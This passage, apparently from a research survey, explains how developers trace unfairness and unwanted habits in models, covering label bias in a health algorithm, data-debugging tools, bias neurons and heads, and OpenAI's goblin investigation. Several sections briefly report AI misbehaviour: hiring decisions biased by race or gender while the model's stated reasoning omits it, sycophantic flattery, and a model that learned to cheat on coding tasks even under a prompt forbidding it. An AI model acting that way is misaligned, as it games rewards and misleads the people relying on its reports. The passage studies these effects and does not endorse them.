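The first term shrinks as data accumulate. If β is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the data halves it. The constant δ would remain even with unlimited data, and consists of the noise plus any bias that more data can't remove. Estimates of δ are uncertain because the first term is usually larger at realistic sample sizes.

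They applied this to Adult, a set of 32,561 US census records, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, which means much of it came from variance. According to the fitted curves, about 4 percentage points of the gap would remain with unlimited data.

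To decide what else to measure, they looked for subgroups with a large gap between women and men. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other occupations. The recorded inputs may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help.

A group's size doesn't determine its error rate. In another test, a model predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. Collecting more data from the smaller group therefore won't always address the cause of a gap in error rates.

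All three terms measure error against the recorded label. Chen and colleagues do not analyze faults in the label itself, which can produce a serious bias even if the model predicts the label equally well for everyone.

### A label that measured spending

The best-documented example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were used to assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They could also see its inputs and what it was trained to predict, which is rare for a commercial product.

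The algorithm used insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Black patients with the median score later cost $5,147 on average, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score, so the result doesn't depend only on how one counts conditions.

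The two findings are compatible because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. An accurate prediction of costs therefore had to underestimate Black patients' illness. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

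To measure the effect on access to the programme, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

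The team then tested whether the label was responsible. They trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only what the models predicted. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
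| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while that group's share of costs fell by only 4.4 percentage points. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that the bias entered with the choice of label.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with costs, this number fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new label is still an indirect measure of need, because a condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Patients who rarely see a doctor may therefore still look healthier than they are.

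Feature attribution alone would not have revealed this problem. Race was not an input, so it would have had no attribution score. Accurate attributions would probably have highlighted past costs and diagnoses, which are sensible predictors of future costs. They would have explained how the algorithm made its prediction, but not whether cost was the right thing to predict. A search for slices with unusually large errors would also have missed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the algorithm's risk scores with health data that it had not been trained to predict.

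*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a way to compare labels with less data, before full-scale training. Its method, AEquity, identified the less biased label in this case from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. AEquity can only compare labels that someone has already thought of and collected.

The choice of inputs still matters when the label is a poor substitute for the outcome of interest. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict costs, using artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following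 year. It also selected more Black patients.

Extra inputs can do this harm because they may improve the prediction of the label while worsening that of the real goal. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain this with arrests, a common substitute for crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes per arrest, and so may be less likely to commit another. A model that has the neighbourhood as an input will nevertheless give that person a higher score, because the police there make more arrests. Leaving out an input helps if, among people with the same values for the other inputs, it is associated with a higher label but a lower value of the real goal, or the reverse.

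Leaving out demographic information can also cause bias. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines an algorithm that scores patients' risk using their family history, which is under-reported to different extents for Black and White people. Without race as an input, the algorithm underestimated the risk of Black participants. When race was included, Black participants made up 74.4% of the higher-scoring half of participants, up from 66.1%. How a model should treat race therefore depends on whether the label or the measurement of an input is at fault.

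### Which training records contribute to unfairness?

If developers suspect the training data, they can search for the records that contribute most to a gap between groups. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, explain how the tool Gopher does this for subsets defined by a few conditions, such as "women aged 45 or over". Gopher can measure unfairness as the difference in how often the model makes a favourable prediction for each group. It then defines a subset's responsibility as the share of this gap that disappears when developers remove the subset and retrain:

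responsibility = (gap before removal − gap after removal) ÷ gap before removal

Removing most of the data could make almost any gap disappear, so Gopher ranks subsets by their responsibility divided by their share of the data. Like Slice Finder, it starts with single conditions and combines them, but it keeps a combination only if its responsibility is higher than that of each subset it came from. Gopher estimates responsibility with influence functions instead of retraining the model for every candidate, and it includes a term for how the records in a subset interact.

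One test used records of 1,000 German bank customers and a simple model that classified them as good or bad credit risks. The model favoured older customers. Gopher's top result was women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training data. Removing them and retraining reduced the gap by 55.2%, which gives a score of 0.552 ÷ 0.05 = 11. The next subset, men aged 45 or over who had repaid all their loans on time, made up 6.25% of the data and reduced the gap by 35.8%, for a score of 5.7.

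Pradhan and colleagues retrained the model, so this result is causal, but it doesn't show that the records are wrong. Most of the older customers in these subsets had good credit ratings, which they may have deserved. Removing these customers weakens the link between age and credit, whether or not that link is accurate, and leaves the model with no older women to learn from. The bank would have to check the ratings before deciding that they caused an error.

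In another test, outside evidence did suggest a fault. Gopher analysed the training records of a model that predicted whether New York police would frisk people they had stopped. The top subset contained records of Black people under 25 whom officers had stopped outdoors and who did not fit a relevant description. Removing these records, 17% of the data, reduced the racial gap by 25.6%. The police practices behind them were unconstitutional, so the labels reflect decisions that a model should not imitate.

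Gopher's ranking can also miss a widespread fault. In the Adult data, the income recorded for married people is their household's income. More of the married people in the data are men, so men appear to earn more. Removing everyone who was married, about 47% of the data, eliminated almost the entire gap between men and women. But this subset was not among Gopher's top results, because the score penalizes large subsets. The influence estimates were also much too low for the neural network in this test. Adding more data of the same kind reduced the gap in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but it would not correct the recorded incomes.

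### Tracing a fault to a step in data preparation

A record can also become wrong between collection and training. Suppose a clinic often leaves out patients' blood pressure, and a cleaning script fills in the average of all patients. A model trained on the result may underestimate the risk of the clinic's sickest patients. Feature attribution could show that the model relied on blood pressure, but not that the script had filled in the values.

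*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) combines attribution with data provenance, a record of the steps that produced each value. A developer starts with a suspicious prediction. The tool uses SHAP to rank the columns of the table by importance, or influence functions or TracIn to rank the training rows. It then traces the top columns or rows back through a graph of the data's history and shows the code that changed them. In the blood-pressure example, this would lead the developer to the line that filled in the missing values.

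If the attribution method picks the wrong column, PROXAI will trace the wrong history. Even with the right column, the history may include many harmless steps, and a step that changed a value didn't necessarily cause the bad prediction. To check, the developer still has to change the step and rerun the whole pipeline, from raw data to output.

*PipeLens* (Hasan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. In its main example, an online shop collects book listings from several sellers and looks for listings of the same book. The pipeline first groups books with similar titles, then counts two listings as a match if their descriptions are similar enough. It passes if its F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches it finds, is above 0.87. When a new seller adds novels in other languages, the score falls to 0.80.

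The pipeline was built on the assumption that all the books were in one language, which is not true of the new data. No single record or line of code is wrong. Fixing the pipeline requires adding a translation step, grouping books by author as well as title, and lowering the required similarity from 0.83 to 0.70. A tool that could only adjust existing settings could not add the translation step.

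PipeLens searches for such repairs by changing the pipeline's settings or structure and measuring the result. Since each run takes time, it uses past runs to estimate roughly how well a changed pipeline would work, and tries the most promising changes first. In tests on four tasks, it repaired the pipelines with fewer trial changes than the alternatives needed.

PipeLens checks its repairs by running them, so it provides better evidence of a cause than a trace of the data's history does. But it can only repair problems that lower the score it is given. The health-care algorithm's pipeline would have passed if its makers had scored it by how accurately it predicted costs.

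## Can social bias in a language model be pinned to particular heads or neurons?

Some components of a trained language model must compute its social biases, whatever stage of development introduced them. If a few attention heads or neurons produced most of a bias, developers could reduce it by switching them off, without new data or retraining. Several teams report finding such components. It is harder to show that these components contribute specifically to bias, and that switching them off makes the model fairer rather than just less capable.

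### Following gender through GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured how much of a gender effect passes through each component. In their example, a model reads "The nurse said that" and gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

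total effect = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

The researchers use activation patching to measure how much of the effect of changing "nurse" to "man" passes through one neuron. They keep "nurse" in the sentence but give the neuron the activation it would have had for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. They also change the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". This gives the direct effect, the part that bypasses the neuron.

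In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The test for attention heads used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer, before and after swapping "she" for "he". Ten of the model's 144 heads reproduced the effect of all 144. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on the profession sentences, compared with 112 for the trained model, so the effect comes from training.

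Ten heads can match the effect of the whole set partly because many of the other heads reduce it. The neurons' individual effects added up to only 4, compared with 112 when the team changed them all at once, so a ranking of single neurons misses most of their effect. In BERT and similar models, the effect was less clearly concentrated in a few heads, and the concentration depended on how the team scored the continuations.

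The measure also mixes stereotypes with grammar. Even in a model with no stereotype about nurses, changing "nurse" to "man" would raise the ratio from 1 to about 13, for a total effect of 12. A neuron can therefore have a large indirect effect just because it represents the fact that a man is a "he", which a developer wouldn't want to remove.

### Switching neurons off

Several studies in 2026 also suppressed the components they found. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of BERT. They turned each of 1,018 stereotypes into ten fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "[blank] are often accused of lacking work ethic", where the missing words are "young people". They used integrated gradients to look for neurons that raised the probability of the missing group, and found one to three per stereotype on average.

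They then set the neurons for each category of bias to zero, usually 13 to 18 at a time. They measured bias by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the right words less confidently. Perplexity on the stereotypes rose, and they conclude that the neurons cause biased predictions. But a damaged model would also become less confident, and the control sentences, which came from other categories of bias, suggest some general damage. In the uncased version of BERT base, the reported increase was 2.34 for the targeted stereotypes and 2.03 for the control sentences. The paper calls the effect on control sentences minimal, which doesn't fit the 2.03 increase. The experiment also had no matched control using randomly chosen neurons.

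The intervention's effect on other abilities depended on the model. Versions of BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment or tone in software developers' messages lost no accuracy on those tasks. In a version without fine-tuning, accuracy on sentiment fell by 46 percentage points, though Voria and colleagues still call the intervention safe.

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) used larger models, four languages and a better attribution target. They blanked out the first word of sentences such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and asked the model to fill it in. They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron widens the gap between the probabilities of "women" and "men". A neuron that raises both probabilities equally scores zero.

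To test the neurons, they used BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different social groups. They scored the questions that leave out the information needed to answer, so that "unknown" is correct:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of wrong answers − 1)

The score is 1 if the model always gives the stereotyped answer and 0 if its wrong answers favour neither group. The team also measured accuracy on general-knowledge questions in the same four languages (English, Chinese, German and Filipino):

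| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | General accuracy before | General accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Intervening on neurons chosen by a different method, which looks for those that activate selectively on biased text, lowered the bias scores by only 1% to 20%, so the choice of neurons matters. But some of Llama's 85% improvement may come from damage to the model. Llama lost the most general accuracy as well as the most bias, and a model that picked answers at random would also have a bias score of 0. The smaller improvements for Gemma and Olmo are easier to believe.

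The neurons also differed by language. When the team picked 500 neurons for each language, Llama's English and Chinese sets shared 31% of their neurons, and its Chinese and Filipino sets shared 12%. A developer who tested only in English could leave much of the bias in Filipino untouched.

A third study found that suppression had almost no effect. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, first looked for neurons in GPT-2 small that were much more active on stereotyped sentences than on others. Some were hundreds of thousands of times as active, though a ratio can be that large simply because its denominator is close to zero. Ablating the top 100 neurons of each type one by one changed the likelihood of the stereotyped sentences by 0.03% or less on average, and nearly half of these ablations made the stereotype more likely.

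D'Souza then trained a probe to recognize stereotyped sentences from the activations of the attention heads. It was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the neurons, chosen by their Shapley values, lowered the probe's accuracy to chance. But ablating the high-scoring neurons in the models themselves barely changed the models' preference for stereotyped sentences on the StereoSet benchmark. Llama preferred the stereotyped sentence in 58.2% of pairs before ablation and 57.7% after, and GPT-2 in 56.0% and 55.9%, where 50% means no preference. The models' general language ability, as StereoSet measures it, hardly changed either.

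The model therefore does not necessarily rely on the same neurons as the probe. D'Souza suggests that a stereotype is a direction in the activations, spread over many neurons, so removing a few hundred leaves most of it in place. The word embeddings may also restore it at later layers, since a probe on GPT-2's embeddings alone reached 73%. This explanation fits the result, but D'Souza did not test it by removing such a direction.

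### Removing part of a head

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tried something close to that within individual heads. The method, ROBIN, starts with pairs of sentences from WinoBias that differ only in their pronouns. It works as follows:

1. Rank the heads by how strongly the model's loss on the pronouns responds to each head's attention weights, and keep the top 20.
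2. For up to 400 pairs, record each head's output on the "he" version and the "she" version, and subtract one from the other.
3. Find the four directions along which these differences are largest.
4. When the model runs, subtract the part of the head's output that lies along those directions and keep the rest.

Jahan measured bias as the average gap between the model's confidence in the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and measured language ability by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexities can't be compared between the BERT and GPT-2 models.

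| Model | Gap: original | Gap: heads zeroed | Gap: ROBIN | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: heads zeroed | Perplexity: ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |

ROBIN reduced the gap about as much as zeroing whole heads did in three of the four models, and raised perplexity by at most 7.2%. The two interventions' rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so most of the difference in perplexity probably comes from how much of each head the interventions removed. Calling a head that responds to gender a "bias head" hides its other functions.

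The fairness result is weaker, because Jahan used the same dataset, WinoBias, to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap. On StereoSet, which Jahan didn't use for the repair, BERT, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 all moved slightly further from neutral. For example, GPT-2's preference for stereotypes rose from 60.2% to 61.7%. Jahan presents ROBIN as a pilot study and doesn't claim that the repaired models are fairer in use.

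### Removing a direction from the whole model

The best evidence that an internal edit can reduce bias in a realistic task comes from a study that didn't choose particular heads or neurons. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. The applications were identical except for signs of race or gender, such as names.

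With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt included details from a real company's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White and female over male applicants. The models' explanations didn't reveal this bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning mentioned neither.

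To remove the bias in four open models, Karvonen and Marks compute the average activations for each group and subtract one from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, with a length of 1. They also calculate m, the midpoint between the two groups' average values along that direction. When the model reads an application, they replace its activations, v, at every layer and every token:

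new activations = v − (v·u − m) × u

Suppose that White applicants have an average value of 2 along the race direction and Black applicants an average of 6, so the midpoint m is 4. Every applicant's value is then set to 4, including one that was originally 5.5. This removes the differences between applicants along this direction before later layers process them, but leaves all other information unchanged. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

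The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 for two versions of Gemma 3. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not work by making the models accept or reject everybody.

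Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short artificial scenarios and tested them on real résumés, which avoids ROBIN's problem of reusing its data. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni group, such as that of the historically Black Morehouse College or of Emory University. The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and left out parts of real hiring such as detailed job descriptions.

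Together with D'Souza's null result, this suggests that directions are a better target for repairs than individual units, although the comparison is indirect because the models and tasks were different. The edit removes information about race and gender throughout the network, but it doesn't show which components turn that information into an unfair decision, which is what developers usually hope to find.

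### What does a "bias head" score measure?

In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim about heads. They asked eight models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. The models gave unfair answers far more often when told to answer directly than when told to think step by step. Their method, DiffHeads, uses a judge to label the responses as fair or unfair. It then scores each head by how strongly its output points in the same direction as the opening words of the response. It treats heads that rank near the top for unfair responses but not for fair ones as bias heads, and sets their output to zero. Han and colleagues report that this reduced unfairness by 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for step-by-step ones, without making the models less useful.

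In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time when prompted to answer directly, compared with 22.5% when prompted to answer step by step, and Llama's figures were similar. Alam then checked whether the head scores could reflect something other than bias.

Response length was an obvious possible explanation, because choosing a group takes fewer words than declining to choose. Alam ranked the heads again by comparing long responses with short ones, regardless of fairness. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that scored high for unfair responses tended to score low for long ones. Four further checks also pointed to length, so DiffHeads seemed to have found heads that respond to short answers.

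An experiment then ruled this out. Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions with four different prompts, including one that asked for a detailed explanation and one that asked for a single short sentence. This produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. Over all the responses, the score of the ten selected heads still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. Within single prompts, the correlation with length ranged from strongly negative to positive, while the correlation with unfairness was always positive:

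| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Think step by step | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Explain in detail | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

The overall correlation arose because the prompts differed in both answer length and the heads' scores. The prompt Alam used accounted on its own for 64% of the variation in the score, while length and the fairness label together accounted for 52%. The experiment doesn't show which feature of a prompt matters, such as its wording or the format it asks for.

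The score follows the unfairness label within each prompt, but this may not support DiffHeads, because we can't tell from these data whether the heads respond to bias or just to words like "men". Under Alam's labelling rule, a response counts as unfair only if it names one of the groups, and short refusals rarely name any. Among the one-sentence answers, the label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases.

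### What happened when Alam removed the heads

Han and colleagues don't specify how to compute the direction of the opening words, so Alam tested two interpretations on each model, using 80 new questions. Ablating the selected heads raised the share of unfair answers by 1 and 11 percentage points in the two Qwen tests and by 9 points in one Llama test. Only the 11-point rise was statistically significant. In the other Llama test, the share fell by 13 points, but Alam excluded this result because 31% of the answers were too garbled or unclear to classify.

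Ablating random heads from the same layers had widely varying effects. Qwen gave unfair answers 76% of the time before ablation and between 64% and 100% of the time afterwards, depending on which random set was removed. A study that compared its chosen heads with a single random set, as is common, could have reached very different conclusions depending on the set it used.

A null result like this could also mean that the experiment was too small to detect anything. To check, Alam ablated the heads that ranked high for fair responses but not for unfair ones. In this test a fair response is usually a refusal to choose, and without these heads the models refused less often. Eight of Qwen's answers and 13 of Llama's changed from fair to unfair, and none changed the other way. Chance would produce a result this lopsided about three times in 100,000.

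This shows that the experiment can detect the effect of ten heads, but not that these ten are special in Qwen. Three of the nine usable random sets changed 12 or more of Qwen's answers from fair to unfair. Under one interpretation of the method, Qwen's supposed bias heads also changed eight answers to unfair and none to fair. The score may therefore reflect something related to refusing, whichever set of responses it starts from.

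The prompt had a much larger effect than any of the selected heads. Alam's questions included a role-play instruction that encouraged the model to choose a group. On 61 questions about protected groups, Qwen gave unfair answers 97% of the time with this instruction and 18% without it.

### Broken answers that count as fair

Ablation can make a model look fairer by damaging its ability to write. On an earlier set of 100 questions, Qwen gave 98 unfair answers. After Alam removed a random set of heads, it gave 80 unfair answers, 2 fair ones and 18 that nobody could classify, many with faults such as doubled words. Counting the unclassifiable answers as "not unfair" lowers the rate of unfairness from 98% to 80%, but excluding them leaves it almost unchanged at 97.6% (80 of 82).

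Leaving unclassifiable answers out of the bias calculation doesn't always prevent a damaged model from looking less biased. The excluded Llama test showed its 13-point improvement even without those answers, because the remaining answers were no longer a fair sample. A developer who looked only at the final percentage would have deployed the most damaged version of the model as the least biased one. Alam therefore recommends checking text quality on the same questions that measure bias, and comparing the chosen heads with at least ten matched random sets.

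### How far the audit reaches

Alam's audit is not an exact replication. It used 60 questions to select the heads, whereas Han and colleagues used 2,516, and it ran compressed versions of both models, with most weights stored in four bits. It also labelled the answers with a set of rules rather than with a language model. The rules agreed with Alam's own labels on 87% of a sample. Han and colleagues don't state how many heads to select, so Alam had to choose a number. The head scores were very consistent between halves of the data, so the small number of questions is less likely to explain the failure, but a larger replication could still find the original effect.

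The audit examined only one design closely, and the experiment with four prompts covered only Qwen. Vig and colleagues, Gamboa and colleagues, and Jahan compare fixed words or sentences, so the length of a model's response can't affect their scores. Alam argues that they have a related problem, because when two sentences differ only in "he" and "she", a component that responds to the pronoun looks the same as one that responds to a stereotype. That is a reason to doubt what their components represent, but Gamboa and colleagues still measured a drop in biased answers on separate questions. Nobody has yet checked how much of Llama's drop came from damage to the model.

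Karvonen and Marks's result is the least affected. They measured the models' decisions directly, on applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, and checked that the models still accepted about as many people. Their repair therefore doesn't depend on correctly identifying a bias head or neuron.

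## How did OpenAI trace unwanted habits in deployed models?

Developers can sometimes trace a habit to its source without looking for the components that produce it. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations, one into GPT-5 models that kept mentioning goblins and the other into an update that made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT's users. The goblin investigation is better documented, and most of its steps use methods from earlier sections, such as slicing and searching the training data.

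### Counting goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly familiar with them. The company checked the model's responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

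These counts confirmed the researcher's impression but didn't explain it. Comparing the periods before and after a release can't separate a change in the model from a change in what people ask about. A word can also nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time OpenAI looked at the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To see what this means, suppose that 400,000 responses contain 300 mentions:

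- The 10,000 Nerdy responses contain 200 mentions, or one for every 50 responses.
- The other 390,000 responses contain 100 mentions, or one for every 3,900 responses.

The Nerdy rate is therefore 78 times the rate elsewhere. The totals are invented, but the ratio would be the same with any others.

OpenAI took this as evidence against a broad internet trend, which it would have expected to spread more evenly. But if goblins had become popular in nerdy writing online, they would also appear mostly when the model imitates that style. The personality's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message, could also produce some goblins without any special training, because the Nerdy prompt asked for "playful use of language". And the people who choose this personality may talk more about fantasy games, which could also lead the model to mention goblins.

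### Which reward favoured the goblins?

The habit seemed to grow from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a task, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. This rules out the possibility that responses with these words scored well only because they appeared in tasks with high scores.

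The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to responses with creature words. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. There must be at least 21, because no smaller number can produce 76.2% (16 of 21). If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, the chance of it favouring creature words in 16 or more of 21 datasets would be 1.3%. Searching through many rewards would make such a chance result more likely, but this reward was for the personality in which most of the mentions of goblins appeared.

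The comparison is still observational. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and those may have raised its score. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word, leaving the rest of the response unchanged and scoring it again, but it doesn't report doing so. The habit could arise either way, since training also reinforces words that merely happen to appear in high-scoring responses. But if the reward favours playfulness in general, using it to train a later model could produce some other tic.

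The reward also doesn't explain the first mentions of goblins, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reported in April 2026 that some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI therefore counted mentions of the creatures during training with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In the example above, if the Nerdy rate doubled to one mention in 25 responses, the rate elsewhere would double to one in 1,950. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

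That reading is plausible, but any other training change that favoured goblins everywhere could also have raised both rates. OpenAI could test this directly by training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and comparing how often they mention goblins in ordinary responses, but it reports no such test.

Later training can spread a habit further. Developers save some of the responses that a model writes during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. If the saved responses mention goblins, the model learns to mention goblins more often, and some of its new responses may end up in the next set of examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that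 most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Such a loop could work quickly. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and these responses are twice as likely as others to be saved for training. About two in 1,000 training examples will mention a goblin. If each new model copies the rate in its training data and the selection stays the same, the rate reaches about 31 in 1,000 after five rounds. If responses with goblins were no more likely than others to be saved, the rate would stay at about one in 1,000. Reusing a model's responses can therefore preserve a habit, but the habit grows only if something in the process favours it.

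The search found examples containing the creature words in GPT-5.5's training data, but it did not show how many came from earlier models or how often GPT-5.5 would have mentioned goblins without them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

Researchers have since studied this kind of spread in small open models, where retraining is affordable. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model on responses that mention goblins, using a single system prompt, and then tested it with that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its responses with that prompt and 50.5% with others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly limited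 to that prompt, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than with others.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training with a prompt that resembles the default changes this persona, so the new behaviour spreads to other prompts, while training with a more unusual prompt mainly changes how the model responds to that prompt. The researchers trained 120 models on four behaviours, including goblin mentions and flattery. The more a prompt's activations differed from those of the default before training, the less the behaviour spread (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B).

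The team also trained models to mention goblins in two rounds, first with no system prompt and then with a specific prompt. The average gap in goblin mentions between that prompt and others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of this drop is expected, because the first round had already taught the habit under the default persona. But goblin training also made flattery spread more widely when the team later taught it under a specific prompt, reducing the gap in flattery between that prompt and others from 20.7 points to 7.4.

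If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the Nerdy training alone would have produced goblins mostly in Nerdy responses, and goblins in the general fine-tuning data would have helped the habit spread. This only loosely supports the idea of a feedback loop, because the models in this experiment learned about goblins by imitation and not from a reward. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks under one prompt cheated about as often under the other prompts, including one that prohibited cheating.

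### A repair that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first counted the goblins. GPT-5.4 Thinking then used the creature words less often. This drop confirms that many of the goblins were in Nerdy responses, but it is little evidence of why they were there. The company also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Its account includes no results from a model trained entirely after these changes, which would have been the best test of the diagnosis.

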